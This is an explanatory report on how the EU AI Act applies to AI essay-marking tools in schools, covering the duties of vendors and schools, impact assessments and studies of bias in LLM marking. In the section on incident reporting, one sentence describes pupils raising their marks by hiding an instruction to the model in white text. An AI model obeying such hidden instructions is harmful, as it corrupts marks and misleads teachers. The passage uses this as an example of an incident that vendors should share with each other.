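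The authorities can obtain the reserved items through the AI Office when they check a high-risk system built on another company's model. An inspector could know more about the data behind the essay tool than the vendor that has to defend it. This arrangement protects developers' secrets but does not help the vendor correct a fault before the tool reaches pupils.

The technical documentation of a high-risk system must include its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. The model developer is unlikely to have these figures for essay marking, because it has neither the marking scheme nor the pupils' essays. Schnurr accepts that a provider can in principle test the finished system by itself, and sees the supplier's results as mainly useful for finding the causes of weak performance. Producing the accuracy figures is therefore largely the provider's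 job, though what it can measure depends partly on what the developer discloses.

The vendor can log much of what it needs, including the essay and instructions it sent, the answer, the time and the model version that the API reported. That should be enough to reconstruct most disputed marks. The vendor normally has no access to the developer's logs, which might show, for example, that a safety filter cut an answer short because an essay described violence. The Act only requires providers to keep logs that are under their control. Schnurr proposes that developers disclose whether they keep such logs and share relevant ones when the vendor suspects a risk.

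Whether developers and vendors tell each other about incidents depends almost entirely on their contracts. The vendor must report serious incidents with a high-risk system to the authorities, but the article on incident reporting does not oblige the vendor's suppliers to help investigate. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but not to vendors. Suppose another company discovers that pupils can raise their marks by hiding an instruction to the model in white text. The essay vendor's tool probably has the same weakness, but no one is clearly required to warn the vendor. Schnurr suggests an industry database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, and wants developers and vendors to warn each other.

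### Notice of model changes

A new version of the model can change the marks the tool gives and affect the tool's legal status, so the vendor needs to know about it in advance.

Signatories to the Code commit to updating their documentation when a model changes and to keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. They do not commit to a notice period or to keeping the old model running. If a pupil appeals in 2030 against a mark from 2028, the vendor might still be able to get a description of the model that produced the mark, but may no longer have access to the model itself.

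Schnurr recommends that suppliers announce changes without waiting for a request, because a vendor cannot ask about an update it has not heard of. Suppliers would then need a way to contact every provider of a high-risk system that uses their product. This would be a small burden for a developer that already sends its customers bills and service messages, but it would be harder for one that sells through cloud companies or releases its model for download.

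Until Article 25(4) applies, a vendor should try to get a contract that fixes the model version, requires at least one school term's notice before the developer retires it, and provides a period in which the old and new versions are both available for comparison. Without such terms, the developer could change the model in the middle of an exam period, and the tool could mark one class's essays with the old model and the next class's with the new one.

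### Proposals and model contract terms

Schnurr published these proposals in June 2026, before the July amendment became law, in the same CERRE series as the paper on evolving systems. The series' corporate support matters because one recommendation would clearly benefit large suppliers. It would let them avoid the duty to make a written agreement by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(2) already allows a similar exemption from the duty to cooperate, but Article 25(4), which requires the written agreement, does not.

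Schnurr sensibly limits this exclusion. A supplier could not rely on it if it had a contract concerning the high-risk system and knew of and accepted the use, for example because it had marketed its product for that purpose. A developer that seeks out education companies as customers and helps them build marking tools would therefore still have to cooperate. A developer that sells API access to thousands of anonymous customers could usually avoid having to cooperate, even if it could easily guess what some of them were building.

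The other recommendations are more balanced. Schnurr wants official guidance on which requests a supplier may decline. A request should relate to a specific duty of the provider, and the provider should be able to ask for more when an input has a greater effect on the system's risks. The essay vendor could therefore ask a lot of its model developer, since the model produces the marks, but very little of the company that supplies its login page. Contracts should also settle what happens when a supplier cannot or will not deliver. The AI Office should specify what information suppliers should share for each high-risk requirement, using the Code's form as a starting point.

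The AI Office could put much of this into the voluntary model contract terms that Article 25(4) allows it to recommend. It would have to publish them free of charge and take account of sector-specific contractual requirements, so it could write terms for education. It does not appear to have published any such terms yet. They would help small vendors most, because a vendor with three employees can more easily ask a developer to accept official wording than its own.

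## What the school must do

The vendor has to certify the essay tool, but a school that buys it has its own duties as the deployer. The European Commission's web page *Article 26* gives the amended text, which sets out most of these duties. They start on 2 December 2027. A school that changes the tool's purpose may also take on a provider's duties.

The grace period for older products also covers the schools that use them, because the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* refer to "operators", a term that includes deployers. A private school using an unchanged older tool might therefore never have these duties, while a state school whose tool is meant for public authorities has until August 2030 to meet them.

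### AI literacy

Schools have had to promote their staff's AI literacy since February 2025, and this duty covers every AI system they use, including chat assistants. An earlier version of the 2026 amendment would have replaced this duty with a mandate for the Commission and member states to encourage literacy, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament rejected that change in March 2026 and proposed the duty to "support" literacy that became law.

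Article 4, as Eduverse reproduces it, requires schools to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. English teachers would therefore benefit more from running ten of last year's essays through the tool and comparing its marks with their own than from a general lecture about chatbots. The duty also covers people who operate the tool on the school's behalf, such as external examiners. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and member states must support schools' efforts.

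From December 2027, the people who oversee the essay tool must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", which is a higher standard than Article 4 sets. A school can comply with Article 4 by offering a course that some teachers never master, but it should not put those teachers in charge of checking the tool's marks.

### Setting up the tool

The school must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the vendor's instructions. If the instructions tell teachers to read each essay before accepting a mark, the school should not let them accept a whole class's marks with one click. Head teachers should read the instructions before buying the tool, because a requirement like this one may use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

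A public authority must also register its use of the tool in the EU database. If the vendor has not registered the tool there, the authority must not use it and must inform the vendor or distributor. The public authority may be the school itself or the municipality that runs it, depending on how the country organises its schools.

Article 26 requires the person overseeing the marks to have the necessary authority. The class teacher is the obvious choice, but a new teacher who needs permission to depart from the tool's proposed mark lacks that authority. The article also requires "the necessary support" for overseers. It doesn't mention time, but a teacher with 120 essays to return by the next morning can hardly check the marks properly. Schools may organise the work as they like, as long as they carry out the oversight measures the vendor specifies.

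The school must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Input data is whatever the system bases its output on, so it includes the pupils' essays, the marking scheme and any sample answers. A single pupil's essay cannot be representative, so this duty makes most sense for the samples. If a school uploads ten sample essays, all written by confident native speakers, the tool may mark down unfamiliar phrasing that a teacher would accept.

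Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace if the workers will be "subject to" it. This clearly includes teachers if the system evaluates their own marking. It is debatable whether it includes teachers who use the system to mark, since the system evaluates their pupils. Utrecht University lists the duty simply as informing employees before use, which is safer.

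### Monitoring, incidents and logs

The school must monitor the tool as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it correctly, the school must stop using it and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A school that stops in the middle of an exam period will have to mark by hand, so it needs to plan for this before the exams start.

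The rules are stricter for a serious incident, which the school must immediately report to the vendor, and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. One wrong mark probably doesn't qualify, but a tool that consistently gave lower marks to pupils of one ethnic origin could well cause a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights.

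Schools must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the tool's purpose. Six months will often be too short for marks that count towards a final grade, because a pupil may appeal in July against a grade that includes a mark from October. If the vendor holds the logs on its own servers, the contract should specify how long it keeps them and how the school can get them.

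### Telling pupils and explaining marks

The school must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This covers a tool that only proposes marks, so from December 2027 the school will have to tell the pupil in the example that a machine helped to mark the essay. Article 26 sets no time or method for doing this and does not mention parents. A notice at the start of the year would probably be enough, although a note beside each mark would be more useful to a pupil who wants to question that mark.

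A pupil can also ask for an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the school must explain clearly what role the AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Three conditions apply:

- the school took the decision on the basis of the system's output;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the pupil in a similarly significant way;
- the pupil considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

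A mark that causes someone to lose a university place should qualify, but the mark for a weekly quiz worth 2% of the year's total probably does not, even though the tool that marks the quiz is high-risk.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the July amendment did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and no essay tool will count as high-risk before December 2027. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

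BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Telling a student only that "an AI tool assisted your teacher" does not meet that standard. A school could instead explain, for example, that the tool proposed 11 out of 20, mainly because the essay used little evidence, and that the teacher read the essay, disagreed with the tool about one paragraph and gave 12. The school can only explain this if it has kept both marks and the teacher's reason for changing the first. The comment a language model writes next to its mark is not enough, because it may not reflect how the model arrived at that mark.

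### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some schools must assess how the tool may affect fundamental rights, such as the rights to education and non-discrimination, before they first use it. Article 27 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, imposes this duty on bodies governed by public law and on private entities that provide public services. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* notes that recital 96 lists education among those services. Private schools are therefore probably covered, though a company that sells recreational courses could reasonably argue that it provides no public service.

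The assessment must have six parts. The table sketches one for the English department of the example school, with invented numbers.

| Required content | Entry for the essay tool |
|---|---|
| The process in which the school will use the system | Teachers upload essays by pupils aged 14 to 16. The tool proposes a mark and comments. The teacher reads the essay and decides. |
| Period and frequency | One school year; four essays per pupil, 960 in all |
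| People affected | 240 pupils, of whom 35 write in a second language and 15 have dyslexia |
| Specific risks of harm | Lower marks for these 50 pupils; wrong marks close to a grade boundary; different marks for equally good essays |
| Human oversight | Teachers mark one essay in five before they see the tool's proposal. A colleague re-marks essays within one mark of a boundary. |
| Measures if harm occurs | Any pupil can ask for a fresh mark by hand. The head of English can suspend the tool and must tell the vendor. |

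This sketch would fit on a page, but carrying it out takes much longer than writing it. If an essay takes ten minutes to mark, the department will spend 32 hours a year on the sample of 192 essays alone. Fifty pupils are also probably too few to show whether the tool treats either group unfairly, so the school needs the vendor's test results for the fourth part, where Article 27 requires it to take the vendor's information into account.

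*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which draws on a semester of AI-assisted marking in a university bioinformatics course, recommends letting students request a manual review because the models still make occasional errors. It also advises teachers to test each new rubric on work they have already marked by hand, since small changes in wording can alter the marks considerably.

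The European Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the template's questions follow the six required parts. A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the assessment relates to the provider's obligations. Deployers could volunteer until 4 December to try the template on one of their systems. The template will become compulsory once final, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online form.

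The school must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority and update it when something changes, for example when the department extends the tool to history essays. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the template before the school starts using the tool. The school does not have to consult pupils or parents either, although they are the people most likely to know how a wrong mark would harm them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for EU-funded researchers, has a section on participation.

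A school that skips the assessment may face a smaller penalty than one that neglects its other duties. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million for breaching the duties in Article 26. Its list of provisions that carry these fines, as given in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, does not include Article 27, which requires the assessment. Member states can still set penalties for a missing assessment, and each decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

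### Data protection

The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in place, and schools must already comply with that law when they use AI to mark. Utrecht University describes itself, when it acts as a deployer, as an end user or data controller. A data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Using the essay tool involves processing pupils' work, names and marks, so the school may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). From December 2027, if the school has to carry out a DPIA, it must use the vendor's instructions and product information to do so.

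The two assessments overlap, so the school can cite or copy relevant parts of one in the other, but neither replaces the other. A DPIA starts from the processing of personal data, so the school would use it to check whether the vendor needs pupils' names and where it stores the essays. The fundamental rights assessment starts from the people affected by the system, so it would still need to cover unfair marks even if the school had removed every name.

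The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa combines a data protection impact assessment with a fundamental rights impact assessment and is 64 pages long. Its questions cover, among many other things, children's data, the lawfulness of using personal data to train AI and the opinions of the people concerned. A university's data protection officer could complete it, but doing so for a single product would be a serious burden for a primary school with eight teachers.

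Data protection law also limits decisions that rely solely on automated processing. A school that puts the tool's marks straight into final grades may therefore already have a legal problem, before any high-risk rule applies. It is less clear whether the limit applies when a teacher accepts every proposed mark without reading the essays, because the teacher formally makes each decision but seems to contribute little to it.

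### Whether teachers catch the errors

The Act's oversight rules rely on teachers noticing wrong marks and changing them. There is very little direct evidence on whether they do. Researchers usually compare an AI's marks with marks that people gave separately, and there seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how much seeing an AI's proposed marks changed teachers' own marks.

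Such an experiment would be easy to design. Two groups of teachers could mark the same essays, with only one group seeing the tool's proposed marks, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Suppose teachers who see no proposal give an essay 11 on average, the tool proposes 14, and teachers who see this proposal give 13 on average. The proposal has moved the average mark by (13 − 11) ÷ (14 − 11), or two thirds of the way from 11 to 14. If the 14 was a planted error, human oversight removed only a third of the error.

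Existing studies show the kinds of error teachers would have to catch. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent marked handwritten university exams using three structured rubric files. Its totals correlated with human totals at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but were 0.68 marks higher on average. A high correlation is compatible with this gap because adding the same amount to every mark does not change the correlation. The gap matters most for students near a grade boundary.

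A teacher who checks one exam at a time is unlikely to notice a bias of two thirds of a mark, since two careful teachers could easily differ by more. A school that relies entirely on such checks will probably miss errors of this kind. The bias only becomes visible when someone compares the AI's average mark with a person's average over many exams that the person marked without seeing the AI's marks.

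Other errors are obvious but rare. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 167 of 2,389 AI comments (7%) on answers to a mock statistics exam. The model made these errors even though the instructors had given it the correct answers, and only 13 of the 38 tasks were free of them. At that rate, a teacher checking one comment for each of 28 pupils would find about two with errors. It is difficult to stay alert for so few, particularly late in the evening.

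One response is to have the system choose which answers the teacher checks. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks short answers on a school's own computers and refers those it is least certain about to a teacher. In a test on 180 answers, it referred 29 (16.1%), which contained 75% of the large marking errors. Teachers would have far fewer answers to read, but they would never see a quarter of the large errors. The test did not measure how well teachers correct the marking of the answers they receive. If they corrected 80% of the large errors referred to them, the school would correct 60% of all large errors.

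Teachers' marks are an imperfect standard too. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025), which compares human and AI marking of 70 handwritten exams, cites evidence of racial and gender bias among teachers. It also mentions the halo effect, in which a teacher's earlier experience of a student influences later marks. An AI's mark could therefore help correct a teacher's if the teacher marks first. If the teacher sees the AI's mark first, the two marks are no longer independent, and agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct.

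Having teachers mark each essay before they see the tool's proposed mark is the most convincing form of oversight, but it removes most of the time saved. The sample in the sketch is a compromise. Blind marking of one essay in five can reveal a general drift in the tool's marks, but the other four get a weaker check. Vendors could help by designing the product to hide the proposed mark until the teacher has entered one. Until someone tests how teachers respond to proposed marks, schools should not treat a teacher's confirmation as evidence that a mark is right.

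### What a small school can manage

There is a strong argument that these duties fall on the party least able to fulfil them. The school cannot inspect the model, has little bargaining power over the vendor and usually employs nobody who understands both AI and human rights law. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess or reduce its risks to fundamental rights, based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five fields, including education. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) wants the Commission to require assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or ask for help. That would improve the assessments, but most schools would have to find that expertise outside their own staff.

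Large institutions can manage more. Utrecht University has an AI governance officer for education and an address where staff can report tools that may be high-risk. It has also chosen a method for its fundamental rights assessments, developed by its own Data School. But its guidance still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules. A village school whose head also teaches will find it harder to keep up with the rules.

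The opposite argument is that only the school knows its pupils and how its teachers use the tool. The vendor cannot know that a third of one class arrived in the country last year, or that the department accepts marks in bulk before the holidays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) states that such agreement is "specific to model, prompt and institution". If so, a vendor's good results at one school do not guarantee accurate marking at another, and someone has to check locally.

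Reading the essays, noticing odd marks and hearing complaints have to stay with the school. But 200 schools that use the same tool do not each need to negotiate a contract, check the database or work out how long to keep logs. A ministry or regional authority could do this once for all of them.

Schools can already get some public help. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free program for deployers, which rates four risk indicators for each fundamental right affected. The program runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, and a school could use it to organise its thinking before completing the Commission's template, though it does not test whether the essay tool marks accurately. Schools can also send questions to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which, according to Limante, gives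 tailored answers.

Joint purchasing could give schools more leverage with vendors. A buyer acting for 200 schools can refuse a product that lacks adequate documentation. The buyer could also demand access to logs, a notice period before the vendor changes the model, and test results for pupils who write in a second language, and could test each update on a shared sample of essays. Each school would still have to appoint and train its own overseers.

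The authority could also write most of the fundamental rights assessment. Article 27 allows a deployer to rely on earlier assessments "in similar cases", or on one by the provider, and does not explicitly require the deployer to have done the earlier assessment itself. A school could take the authority's text on the tool and its general risks, and add details of its own pupils, oversight arrangements and complaints procedure. The Commission could confirm in the final explanatory notice that this is allowed, and school authorities have until 15 January 2027 to ask for that confirmation.

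## What tests of bias have found

A school that lists lower marks for second-language writers as a risk in its fundamental rights assessment also needs to know how likely that risk is. Researchers have mainly tested for this kind of bias by attaching different names or backgrounds to identical work, comparing a model's marks with human marks for real groups of students, or rewriting an answer in another style of English while trying to keep its content the same. These methods can give different results because a model whose marks don't change with a student's name can still give lower marks for the way that student writes.

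### Identical work, different student

If researchers change only a student's name or description, any consistent difference in the output must come from that change. Such a test provides little evidence about tools that never receive a student's name or background. It also doesn't measure any effect of how students from different backgrounds write.

Most published tests of bias in marking are old or small. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores when the description of the student's race, social class or school type changed. In a demonstration for *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT scored one third-grade essay higher when the researchers attributed it to a White student than to a Black student. A single essay proves little, because models can mark the same text differently each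 time, as Mühlhoff's tests of German marking tools showed. A convincing test needs many essays or many repeats of each request.

The evidence is better on written feedback, most of which the Commission's draft would not classify as high-risk. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o and three older or smaller models comment on 600 essays by US eighth-graders, adding one sentence about the student to some of the requests. When that sentence said the student was an English language learner, the models focused on spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and commented less on evidence and argument than they did on the same essays with no description of the student. Essays attributed to Black students received more praise and fewer corrections than those attributed to White students.

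To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description. They then calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out common words and words that belonged to the essay topic.

| Description of the student | Share of typical words with no description | Increase in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
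| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 (3.5–4.1) |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 (3.2–3.5) |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 (1.8–2.0) |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 (0.4–0.7) |

The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are narrow, but the increases are probably somewhat too large. Tan and colleagues chose the typical words from the same feedback in which they then counted them, which by itself produces some increase. Not every difference is unfair. A teacher who tells a tool that a pupil has a learning disability presumably wants different comments, though not necessarily the simpler language and lower expectations in the models' feedback.

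When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A school can therefore probably avoid much of this problem by not telling the tool about a pupil's background unless the teacher has a reason to.

Some models also seem to ignore a stated gender. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models on 600 student essays. They described the author as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school, and measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference between John and Emily. The difference was small for GPT-5 mini (0.2 standard deviations), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.6) and large for Llama 3 8B (1.2).

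These figures show that the comments differed, but not that either student received worse ones. The type of school also changed with the name, so gender may not be the only cause. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues swapped gendered words inside the essays. All six models' feedback shifted when male words became female, with effects of 0.26 to 0.29, but there was almost no shift when female words became male. Nobody has a good explanation for this asymmetry. Some swaps also slightly changed what the essay was about, for example when cowboys became cowgirls.

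### Placement, admissions and behaviour plans

Descriptions of students matter more in placement and counselling, because the model often has to judge the student rather than a piece of work. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that were told to act as a school counsellor and choose one of four answers to each question. One question was whether a student belonged in a remedial or an advanced class. The study compared 14 descriptions, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male", with a plain "student" and collected 243,000 answers.

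After a correction for the large number of tests, 111 of 756 comparisons (14.7%) showed a statistically significant difference. The largest gaps were related to students' wealth. When given no other information about the student, the models rated the prospects of low-income students after graduation 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than those of someone described only as a "student", and those of affluent students 0.39 points higher. The models were also more likely to recommend affluent students for advanced classes and programmes for gifted pupils.

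A school placing a pupil would normally know more than the family's income, so the results for fuller descriptions are more useful. With vague descriptions, the average difference was 0.19 points in either direction. With concrete figures, such as grades and attendance, it fell to 0.07, and some of that is probably chance. A school that uses a model for placement should therefore give it the pupil's record rather than a teacher's general impression.

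Results also differed between models. For GPT-5.2, 13 of the 14 descriptions made no significant difference overall. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the widest gap between rich and poor students. DeepSeek Reasoner did not improve when it received concrete figures. Even among students with average grades, it rated those with a description 0.29 points higher than those without one.

In simulated admissions decisions, poorer applicants did better. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, created 30,000 fictional US applicants, using real data on how grades, test scores and income are related. They asked four small open models to admit or reject these applicants at 60 colleges. Depending on the model, the odds of admission were 1.86 to 5.87 times as high for applicants who qualified for a low-income fee waiver as for comparable applicants who did not. If a model admitted 10% of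 applicants without a waiver, it would admit between 17% and 39% of comparable applicants with one.

This preference changed with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers told the models a college's exact acceptance rate, the preference became stronger in two of them and weaker in a third. The fourth, Llama 3.1, rejected nearly everyone until the researchers asked it to give reasons, and then it admitted a plausible number of applicants. A university that tested only one wording could easily reach the wrong conclusion about how a model treats poor applicants.

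Models can also favour poor students in one task and disadvantage them in another. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that a Mistral model recommended universities with reputation scores 41% lower when it was told that students were poor than when it was told they were rich. In the admissions experiment, a Mistral model favoured poorer applicants. These results are compatible, since an admissions officer may give credit for hardship while an adviser may assume that a student cannot afford a famous university. A vendor therefore cannot use a good result in admissions as evidence that its model gives applicants fair advice.

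The best-known test of products that teachers use concerns behaviour plans. Education Week (2025) reports that Common Sense Media, a US non-profit organisation, asked Google Gemini and MagicSchool, an AI assistant for teachers, how to deal with disruptive students, changing only the students' names between requests. Answers about Annie tended to offer strategies for calming the situation, those about Lakeesha tended to suggest "immediate" responses, and those about Kareem tended to contain little specific advice.

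The companies said they could not reproduce these findings, according to Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*. Such disputes are hard to settle when a product gives a different answer each time and its maker can change it at any moment. The pattern appeared only over many tests, so a teacher who asks for a single pupil's plan could not notice it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI to write behaviour plans, progress reports or education plans for pupils with disabilities. Its reason, which applies regardless of race, is that these documents need information gathered over a long time and the tools work from very little.

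### The model's marks against human marks

Comparing a model's marks with human marks for the same essays has the advantage of using real students' writing. If the model marks one group more harshly than human markers do, and not another group, something about the first group's essays affects the model and the markers differently. But the human marks may be biased too, and a model that exactly reproduced the markers' biases would show no difference.

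In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on 480 marked essays. The model marked 12,100 essays by speakers of 11 first languages. The essays came from the TOEFL, an English exam that many universities use in admissions, and human markers had sorted them into low, medium and high levels. Within each level, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher marks than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points at the low level, 0.33 at the medium level and 0.30 at the high level.

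A gap of that size can change a student's level. Of the essays that human markers had placed at the low level, the model gave a higher level to 52% of the 321 by speakers of the four European languages, but to only 34% of the 500 by speakers of the three East Asian languages. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25. The model agreed with the human markers on 86% of the high-level essays by German speakers but on only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

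Gayed cannot say for certain that this is bias. The high level covers human marks from 4 to 5, and the public data do not include the exact marks. If German speakers at this level mostly earned a 5 and Japanese speakers mostly a 4, the model was partly right to separate them. It may also, or instead, be reacting to sentence structure, typical errors or ways of organising an argument that the marking scheme does not penalise.

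The mix of essays used for fine-tuning does not seem to explain the gap. In Gayed's study, Chinese speakers had written more of the training essays than any other group but still received lower marks than average for their level. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers, yet the model marked Korean speakers more harshly and Spanish speakers more generously. Badola et al. (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Supgroup Representation in AI-Generated Texts*, a memorandum from ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL, warn that a scoring model may favour groups over-represented in its training data. The concern is reasonable, but Gayed's results suggest that a vendor cannot assume that adding more essays from a group will make the marks fair to it.

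A model can also disadvantage a group without reacting to anything specific to that group. The Hechinger Report describes an ETS study of about 13,000 essays in which GPT-4o gave lower marks than human markers did, and the gap was largest for Asian American students. Human markers gave 732 essays the top mark of 6, while GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian Americans had the highest average marks, so they had more top marks to lose. If a model turned every 6 into a 5 and changed nothing else, a group in which 20% of students earned a 6 would lose 0.2 points on average, while a group in which 5% did would lose 0.05.

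That effect might be fairly easy to reduce by giving the model marked examples, which ETS did not do with GPT-4o. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), which did give models a few examples, found little difference in scoring errors between Asian and non-Asian writers, or between older and younger ones, for every model except OLMo 2. On two of the five types of writing task, the differences reached 5%. The two studies used different essays, so the examples may not fully explain the different results, but a vendor can cheaply test whether adding them helps.

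#### Gender and first language in US classrooms

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks for 5,592 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Gender made almost no difference. First language made some difference, mainly where GPT-4o had correctly guessed it from the essay in a separate request. In those cases, the gap between GPT-4o's marks and the human marks was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. This figure measures only the size of the errors, so it does not show whether non-native speakers received lower marks.

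Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can partly recognise students' backgrounds and that this is linked to bias. The evidence that it recognises backgrounds is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o guessed students' first language with an average accuracy of 82%, but 90% of the students were native speakers, so labelling everyone a native speaker would have been right more often. GPT-4o did better than this rule on the one topic with many non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time and the rule 75%.

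The link with bias also has a simpler explanation. The non-native writers GPT-4o identified correctly were probably those whose essays contained the most second-language features. The model may have scored these features inconsistently without inferring anything about the writer. The sample is also limited, since only 561 of the students were non-native speakers and two thirds of them wrote on the same topic.

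Other researchers have found no significant bias. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yancey and others in which GPT-4's marks for short essays by language learners showed no significant bias by gender or first language. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) reports no bias against English learners in the marking of science answers, as long as the training data were large enough. That study used BERT, an older type of language model that has to be trained for each marking task, so it is weak evidence about chat assistants. But its result fits the idea that language background affects marks less when the marker is checking for a scientific fact than when it is judging an essay.

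### The same answer in different English

Researchers can test that idea directly by writing an answer in several styles while trying to keep the content the same. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to mark only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

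The essays still lost marks. The table shows the average loss on a ten-point scale, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published effect sizes.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.9 (1.7–2.1) | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.4 (1.1–1.6) | 0.9 (0.8–1.0) |
| Grammar errors | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) |

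In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant, and that one could easily be due to chance. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as marking becomes more subjective. That is plausible, but both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for a difference to appear.

The essay result is large enough to take seriously, with two reservations. The researchers wrote all the essays themselves, and slang can make an argument less precise, so the content may not have stayed exactly the same. Real pupils also rarely write as consistently as these examples. Still, the result should concern a vendor whose main protection is a standing instruction telling the model to ignore grammar. Such an instruction may help, but the vendor needs to test whether it does.

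Whether a lower mark for non-native phrasing is unfair depends on the exam. A language teacher may be marking the phrasing itself, but a history teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands the causes of a war usually is not. The same tool could therefore be fair for a language exam but unfair for a history exam.

Evidence on dialect bias comes mostly from outside schools. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Models rated the writers of the African American English versions lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, although the request didn't name the dialect. The bias grew when the models received both versions together. Judging character from tweets differs from marking essays, but the result is a reason for caution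 about tools that rank applicants' statements against each other instead of assessing each one separately.

### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-generated text is unfair if it wrongly flags one group of writers more often than others. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on essays that people had written for the TOEFL and on essays by US eighth-graders. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly classified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the American ones. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

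The likely cause is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Chatbot text tends to be predictable, and so does text by people writing in a second language with a small vocabulary. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors got wrong had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

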